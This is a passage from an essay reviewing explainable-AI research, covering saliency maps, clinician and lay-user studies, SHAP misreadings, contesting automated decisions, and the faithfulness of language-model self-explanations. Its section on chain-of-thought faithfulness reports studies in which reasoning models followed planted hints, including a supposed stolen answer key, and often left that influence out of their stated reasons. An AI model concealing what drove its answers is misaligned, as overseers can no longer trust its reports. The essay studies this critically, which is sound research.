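Adebayo and colleagues reasonably conclude that no method was effective for people who did not know what to look for, because none of those groups clearly rejected the faulty model. However, SmoothGrad did lower the median rating of the faulty model by a point without lowering that of the sound one. Only people who knew about the possible faults and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below 3.

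The maps could highlight the tag even when the network ignored it. The researchers trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag and checked that others ignored it, then measured how closely each network's maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, plain gradients for dog breeds scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. These 2022 results agree with Clark's later finding that a visible mark can appear important whether or not the network relies on it.

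Maps of X-rays without the tag can't highlight it, so someone who inspects only untagged X-rays won't learn about the tag from them. A blur has no outline for a map to pick out, and all the attribution methods also struggled with a network that relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) had more hopeful results. It measured how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on a spurious feature, and often found a good deal, but in forms that people often can't perceive. If so, a computer might use saliency maps to find faults in a network that people miss.

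Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found one in this way. Their method, SpRAy, computes maps for many pictures of the same class and groups the maps with similar patterns. When they applied it to the deep network that had passed the horse test, it found an unusual group of aeroplane pictures. The network was using the padding that the software had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps themselves. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

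Some of the same researchers later reported, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), that explanations had revealed widespread shortcuts in models trained without labels. So maps can help expose unsuspected faults, especially when researchers compare many maps and then test what they find.

### Testing what a map suggests

Some researchers have used the map itself to test whether a model relies on the wrong feature. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reported that a map from a neural network gave high relevance to a watermark on a horse picture, and took this as confirmation that the network relied on the watermark. Clark's experiment showed that this inference is not safe. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* more cautiously reports that maps highlighted tubes, wires and annotations,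 "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts.

A single map also can't show that a model relies on a feature in general, because it describes only one picture. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, people who say that a model relies on a watermark mean that it is likely to do so in any picture that contains one.

Changing the feature in many pictures tests the general claim directly. To make sure that their faulty networks really were faulty, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures that a network had not assigned to a class *j*, added the spurious feature *c*, and counted how many moved into that class:

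score = P( *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted class. If adding a hospital tag to 100 X-rays of older people makes the network classify 90 of them as children, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and every feature they tested. Edits can have side effects, so it helps to compare their effects with those of irrelevant edits of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

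Editing a feature shows whether the network uses it, but not why. Changing the second thermometer's reading also changes the model's output, although that reading is unrelated to illness. To find out whether the network has learned a shortcut, we can count how often the feature occurs with each label in the training data, then test the network on data where the feature and the label are unrelated. In Clark's experiment, these checks clearly separate the first two groups of networks.

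Each of these checks can be done without a saliency map, but only after someone has thought of the feature. Nobody had counted the tags in the horse pictures before a map drew attention to one. A map can suggest a feature to test, but the evidence that the network relies on it comes from the test.

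## Do explanations mislead the people who act on them?

Unlike a developer, a doctor who sees a suspicious saliency map usually can't run more tests on the network, and has to decide whether to follow its prediction while a patient waits. In a randomized experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help with that decision.

In one study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw an AI prediction for six patients, advice from an imaginary colleague for one, and neither for the other two. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

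Some of the predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, as the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points:

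| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not undo the harm. Clinicians who saw them lost 2.2 points less than those who didn't, about a fifth of the loss, and the difference was not significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the biased model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray and to ignore its predictions.

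Some maps lowered people's opinion of a faulty dog classifier in the experiments described earlier, where the task was to judge the model. Jabbour's clinicians were assessing a patient instead, and they could use the map as a warning only if they knew it was supposed to show what the model relied on. Jabbour's experiment was an online survey, so it doesn't show how carefully clinicians would look at such maps on a ward.

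### Accepting more advice, good and bad

An explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree more often with a model that is usually right. Suppose people answer yes/no questions with a model's help, and an explanation makes them accept an extra fraction *d* of its answers, whether right or wrong. If the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, people gain *da* correct answers and lose *d*(1 − *a*):

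change in accuracy = *da* − *d*(1 − *a*) = *d*(2*a* − 1)

If people accept a model's answers 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points when the model is right 87 per cent of the time and not at all when it is right half the time.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most of the earlier evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from tasks where the model alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with the model's help 74.6 per cent, and the model alone 87.0 per cent.

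Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who had the model's help were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the model's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

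In a pilot with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that counted against the model's answer as well as those that supported it. People who saw both were less likely to follow wrong answers, but overall they did no better than people who saw only the supporting words. In the main study, the researchers showed both sides only when the model was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy either.

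More persuasive explanations can have larger effects in both directions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

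| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmaps made little difference. The written reasons did best overall, but only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the written reasons added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the written reasons would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 58 per cent.

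Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a skin condition from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, with or without explanations. The published version of the paper, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (2026), concludes that experienced doctors "remained resilient". However, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

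Medical students doing the same task were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", which Xu and colleagues take as further evidence that expertise protects people. But they called someone deferential if the model was also right on every photograph that person got right. A student who ignored the model but got the hard photographs wrong would also count as deferential.

Zewe's article for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written reasons, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = .268).

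### Would a probability work better?

If fluent explanations make people too trusting, a plain statement of uncertainty might be safer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. In their first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their confidence rose significantly only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

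In the second experiment, students in groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2 per cent of the time (about 13 of 80 cases). Students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did so 37.5 per cent of the time (about 30 of 80).

The variation across the four groups that had AI help was not quite significant (*p* = .055), although the difference looks large. The two groups also saw answers from different models. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, so DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups.

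Cohen and colleagues' third experiment had the opposite result. On LSAT questions, students with explanations from ChatGPT-5 were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent for students with probabilities and 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. The AI alone was right 60 per cent of the time. Students with explanations accepted more of the right answers than any other group and also corrected more of the wrong ones, though still fewer than half (47.5 per cent).

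The advantage in accuracy is clear, but the one in catching errors is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying mistake. The probabilities were also less useful here than in the puzzles, since the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

The LSAT result makes sense if the explanations helped students check the answers. Someone who claims that 2,701 is not a prime number can add that it equals 37 × 73, and anyone can confirm this without trusting them or knowing how they found the factors. Similarly, a student can check each step of a written argument against the question, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to check. An explanation that people can check may improve their decisions even if it is not faithful to what the model computed.

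Marking exactly where a brain scan shows bleeding may work the same way. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone reviewed each scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their diagnoses, especially in difficult cases with bleeding.

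*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and Yesil (2026) gives its main figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. If a reader were right 80 per cent of the time without AI, this would raise their accuracy to 88 per cent. But the figure compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added to the prediction. It also excludes cases where the AI was wrong.

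Gaube and colleagues found that ignoring correct advice did more damage than following incorrect advice. This may be partly because the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. On 50 scans, it would give correct advice on 40 and incorrect advice on 10, so a reader who ignored a tenth of the correct advice would make four mistakes, while one who followed three-tenths of the incorrect advice would make three. Still, making people more willing to accept advice is useful when they reject too much good advice, as these readers did. The annotations did not save significant time, so checking them may have taken some effort.

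Other studies also found benefits, though modest ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence in a quiz question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations.

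Even the format of a written explanation can affect its readers' decisions. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

### Experts who misread the display

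*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists, who might be expected to interpret explanations better than doctors or patients because they build models. They received a model that predicted incomes from census data and a tool for understanding it. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its graphs show the model itself.

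The researchers had planted common faults in the data. They changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists identified this problem. Three recognised that the data included education twice, which splits its importance between two columns. One noticed that three differently named job categories all meant a federal employee.

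The data scientists did better on other questions. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, and eight could suggest improvements after looking at explanations of 20 errors. But the experiment had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered. It does show that an expert can see correct information about a model and not recognise what it means.

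Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the graphs showed, although they had received standard tutorials. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious results, even when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists were less prone to this.

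### From the model to the world

Some researchers treat an explanation of a model as a finding about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of these, 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper used SHAP to infer what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

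A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a guest's satisfaction falls by 0.1 for every minute spent waiting at reception, the average wait is 10 minutes, and a model has learned this perfectly. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the slope times the distance from the average. A guest who waited 4 minutes gets

−0.1 × (4 − 10) = +0.6

The value is positive because this guest waited less than most. Someone who takes it to mean that waiting raises satisfaction has the relationship backwards, even though the model and the explanation are both correct.

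Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which every true relationship was linear. The explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's signed difference from its average helps. For example, if a feature is 6 below its average and its SHAP value is 0.6, the division gives the correct slope of −0.1. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of these remedies eliminated the problem, and the researchers recommend using the explanations only to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

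Better explanation methods alone would not stop people from being misled. Suppose hotel guests care about the size of their room but not its price, and price is always proportional to size. A model that uses only price can then predict satisfaction as well as one that uses only size. A perfectly faithful explanation of the price model would show that higher prices go with higher satisfaction, but a hotel that raised its prices for that reason would not make its guests more satisfied.

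Even if a model predicts accurately and an explanation describes it faithfully, the model may rely on patterns that don't cause the outcomes. To find out, the hotel would have to change the price while keeping the rooms the same, or find other evidence that separates the effect of the price from that of the rooms.

### Challenging a decision

The danger for people subject to an automated decision is that an explanation gives them a reason but no way to show that the decision is wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what they are entitled to know in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), the 2025 case described earlier. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated them a poor credit risk.

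The court held that such a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out a detailed account of every step. The court tied this right to the right to contest an automated decision, which is also part of European data protection law. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

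Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations of the usual kinds give people only weak grounds for a challenge. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above *τ*. By its own standard, it should follow the first rule below, but in practice it follows the second:

- Approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is the applicant's true details and *p* is the true chance of repayment for people with those details.
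- Approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *x̃* is the details on file and *p̂* is the model's estimate.

A decision can go wrong because the model's estimate is wrong or because the recorded data is wrong. LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations describe only how the model's estimate *p̂* behaves near the recorded input *x̃*, so by themselves they don't reveal the true probability *p* or the true input *x*.

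Common sense can help people spot an error in a model from an explanation, but it may not tell them which prediction is wrong. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's score, something is probably wrong with the model, but the error may be in the scores for larger loans. Suppose the bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and the model estimates 70 per cent for a loan of €10,000 and 75 per cent for €12,000. The first estimate could be correct and the second too high, in which case the bank was right to refuse an applicant who wanted €10,000. Similarly, if a counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would lend to someone almost identical, that approval may be the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations can show that there is an error in this application or a similar one, which is not enough to overturn this decision.

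They identify three kinds of evidence that would be enough:

- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support give this person a different decision.
- **Incorrect data.** Some of the person's details are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision.
- **Missing evidence.** Something that the model didn't consider would overrule its prediction. A student whom a detector accuses of cheating might have a recording of themselves writing the essay.

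People may be able to provide the missing evidence themselves. The court's ruling helps them identify incorrect data, because they must be able to learn which of their data the company used. Conflicting models are the hardest evidence to obtain, because an applicant can't train a rival credit model and, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, the decision maker has little incentive to provide evidence against itself.

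In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a decision from having the evidence to challenge it. He examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used a company's hiring results to show that its software rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000.

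These figures don't show that access to evidence caused the wins. Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. His coding may also exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have stronger cases.

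Stewart proposes giving people a right to submit altered details to the system and see whether the decision changes. This goes further than a counterfactual explanation, because the person chooses what to test. An applicant could find out whether correcting a mistake in their file would lead to approval, or whether changing only their age would. But the answers would still come from *p̂*, so an applicant with accurate details on file could learn how the model treats them and still be unable to show that its estimate is wrong.

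## Do newer kinds of explanation escape these limits?

Most of the models discussed so far return a class or a number, but a language model returns text, which may be hundreds of words long. Its prompt may contain thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). It writes one token at a time, using the prompt and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It can also write an explanation of its own answer if asked.

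### Attributing a long text to its prompt

The older methods still work on language models, where they explain the probability of a chosen output token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes how gradient times input uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Occlusion masks or replaces part of the prompt and measures the change in the output token's log-probability. For example, if removing "not" lowers the next token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, "not" scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39.

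Researchers usually check these scores with the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests described at the start. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) removes tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. These inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output on them may be arbitrary.

According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), some versions of these tests are also flawed because they use each token's score as the probability of keeping it. Suppose one method scores every token at 0.9 and another scores every token at 0.3. Neither distinguishes any token from any other, but the first looks more faithful because the test keeps about 90 per cent of the prompt and the output hardly changes. A fair comparison has to keep the same amount of text for both methods.

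Whole sentences are harder to test, because a model can make the same point in different words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes part of the input, lets the model write a new text, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. In its test on biographies, removal had a limited effect for every attribution method, because language models can write plausible text from memory. Without the line in the prompt that gives Marie Curie's birthplace, the model may still write "Warsaw". Removing one source therefore doesn't show whether the model was using it, as with the alarm that either of two signs can set off.

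A model's own earlier sentences can also hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that a train leaves at 3 and takes 4 hours, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, so it arrives at 7". The last token may depend mostly on the earlier "7", so an attribution of that token alone would give too little credit to the 3 and the 4 in the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence back through the intermediate steps. This scored better than the usual approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average, across five attribution methods, two models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B), two datasets and two removal tests. These are relative gains on small models, and they don't show whether a reader could use the attributions to predict anything.

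### Asking the model for its reasons

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested whether a model's own explanations help others predict its answers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, released between 2022 and 2024, yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and had each model explain its answers. A judge saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer an edited version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" The judge made each prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it.

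When the judges were language models, explanations raised accuracy considerably. The table shows the average gain in percentage points:

| Judge | Step-by-step reasoning | Justification written afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Stronger | 14.9 | 15.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning therefore had no clear advantage over a justification written afterwards. The stronger judge gained less partly because it already predicted more answers correctly without help.

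People gained much less. In a study of GPT-4's explanations, 28 participants were right 61.4 per cent of the time without them and 63.4 per cent with them, which is about 14 more correct answers in 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group answered twice without explanations, so even the small gain could come from answering a second time.

The judges and the people may have been doing slightly different tasks. People had to guess every time, but a judge could decide that the available information didn't settle the answer, and those cases seem to have counted as wrong. If so, part of the judges' gain came from guessing more often. The judges were also poor substitutes for people, since they matched people's yes/no predictions only about 60 per cent of the time.

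Participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant applied that fact directly to the edited question. After reading another explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

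Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records about patients, employees and moral dilemmas into questions, and used similar real records as the edited versions. Five language models predicted the answers. Mayne and colleagues then calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

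gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, the gain is a third of the possible improvement (0.1/0.3). The 18 models' explanations produced between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Only a small part of that benefit came from the models' knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. So another model's account of why someone might give that answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth is still interesting because even stronger models could not supply it.

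For between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, all five predictors made wrong predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also do nothing when the men and women changed places, but it swerved into the men.

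### What stated reasons leave out

One test of an explanation is whether it helps predict the model's answers to similar questions. Another is to plant something that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this second test on 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

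Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, from 79.4 per cent for the stolen answer key to 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

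These rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which accepted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, the two classifiers gave 97.3 and 53.9 per cent, probably because a model can mention the professor but give a different argument as its reason. Young also notes that a 2025 study found rates of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

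Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. I think that goes further than the evidence, because the prompt was to choose an answer, not to list what had influenced it.

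Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the reasoning may only be incomplete, because more of the hints appeared when many chains of reasoning were sampled for each question. With 16 samples, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90 per cent of questions. But if each sample had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a chance of about 13 per cent would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is roughly 0.9. Someone who read only one explanation would then usually miss the hint.

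This variation also makes faithfulness harder to define. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests treat one run as decisive, although the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. It also says that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. Mayne and colleagues found that randomness in Qwen3-32B's answers would limit even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question to 77.8 per cent of the possible improvement. The explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

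An explanation can omit the real cause of an answer and still help people predict the model. Suppose a model chooses B because the prompt says a professor recommends it, but justifies B by saying that a certain reaction releases heat. If the model uses the same fact elsewhere, a reader can predict its answers to other questions about the reaction. But the reader will mispredict the model's answer if someone changes the professor's recommendation to C. The explanation "I followed the professor" would be faithful, but on its own it wouldn't help the reader predict answers to questions that don't mention a professor.

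So Mayne's results and Young's are compatible. Mayne changed ordinary facts about a patient or employee, which explanations tend to discuss, while Young planted influences that a model might have reason not to mention. A good score on a test like Mayne's is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would reveal the kind of influence Young planted.

### Looking inside the network

Attribution links an output to parts of the input without showing what happens in between. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it might highlight "capital" and "Dallas" but wouldn't show whether the model computed "Texas" as an intermediate step. To find out, researchers look for internal features, which are patterns of network activity that correspond to ideas, and for circuits, which are chains of these features that lead to an output.

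In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found features for Texas active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed this prompt. When they replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A year earlier, they had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model started mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers. These are some of the method's most convincing results, because the researchers used an explanation to choose a change and then saw the expected effect.

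Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, collect evidence that newer explanation methods often have the same problems as saliency maps. The researchers have an interest in the question because they work for Guide Labs, a company that offers an alternative, but the evidence they cite comes from others.

One method trains a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity, such as whether a word is plural. Probes can succeed even when the internal representations are random. If a random network always represents "dogs" by the same list of numbers, a probe can learn that this list goes with a plural word. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probes for grammar have also failed to generalise from one kind of text to another.

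Another method, the **sparse autoencoder**, learns a large dictionary of internal features and describes the network's activity at each point as a sum of a few of them. Training it again from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. This is possible because one pattern of activity can have several exact descriptions:

(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = 1 × (1, 1)

One dictionary might describe this activity as two active features, and another as a single feature. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which description matches how the network works. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 result in which partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, reading information from the network and editing its behaviour. A successful edit is therefore more convincing when researchers show that a random direction doesn't work equally well. The dead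 salmon paper similarly recommends comparing explanations with those of random networks.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin responds to these difficulties by proposing that people build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In the 2019 version of the argument, an explanation that matched the model on every input would be an equivalent model, so people could use it instead. Any other explanation is wrong on some inputs, and users can't tell which ones.

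Rudin denies that interpretable models are usually much less accurate than opaque ones. For tables of data with meaningful columns, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once someone has prepared the data carefully. The short rule for predicting re-arrest, quoted at the start, is about as accurate as COMPAS. More generally, Rudin argues, many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

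The argument is strongest for the tables of loan and medical data common in research on LIME and SHAP. It is weaker for language models because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, they have no known simple equivalent. A simpler model that people could follow would be of little use if it couldn't do the task.

Because many models fit the data equally well, Madsen and colleagues instead propose choosing the terms of the explanation before training. Two models with almost the same accuracy can give the same feature attributions with opposite signs, so even a faithful explanation may describe an accident of training.

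### A language model built to be explained

They did this with Steerling-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters. Their supervisor was Julius Adebayo, whose randomization tests exposed flaws in several saliency methods in 2018. They first used language models to label the training text with about 33,700 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tone of voice. During training, Steerling-8B learned to recognise these concepts and make its predictions through them.

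Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts. The first, *k*, combines the named concepts that are active. The second, *u*, combines some of about 100,000 other concepts that the model learned without labels. The third, *ε*, is whatever is left over. The score for a possible next token *y* is then

score(*y*) = *k*·*W_y* + *u*·*W_y* + *ε*·*W_y*

where *W_y* is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose "goal" has a score of 5, of which 3 comes from a concept for football, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the leftover part. Setting the football concept to zero at this point lowers the score to exactly 2. Few post-hoc methods can promise anything so precise.

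The guarantee covers only this last step, not how the rest of the network identified football as relevant, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a label is complete. In their own example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, so the label would mislead the reader even though the calculated contribution was correct.

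By their measure, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the contributions to the output, or 89.3 per cent in the version trained to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so a model that relied on named concepts for 80 per cent of its output could get the same figure as one that relied on them for 10 per cent.

The training also gives input attribution a better baseline. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask marks missing text in the same way it did during training, unlike a list of zeros. But the attribution method, Integrated Gradients, moves gradually from the mask's embedding to the real token's, and training included only the two ends of that path, not the mixtures in between. The method is also still complete, so the impossibility theorem discussed earlier is a reason for caution about what its scores reveal.

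The steering tests show why an exact calculation at the end of a network isn't enough to control it. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, no matter how strongly they added the direction. They then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. Its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its fluency score rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Describing the concept in a prompt to the earlier version had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for fluency, so prompting did about as well as steering on the combined measure.

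### The cost, and whether people can follow the result

Steerling-8B performs worse than the better open models of similar size. The table shows average scores in per cent on two sets of benchmarks, one for base models and one for models trained to follow instructions:

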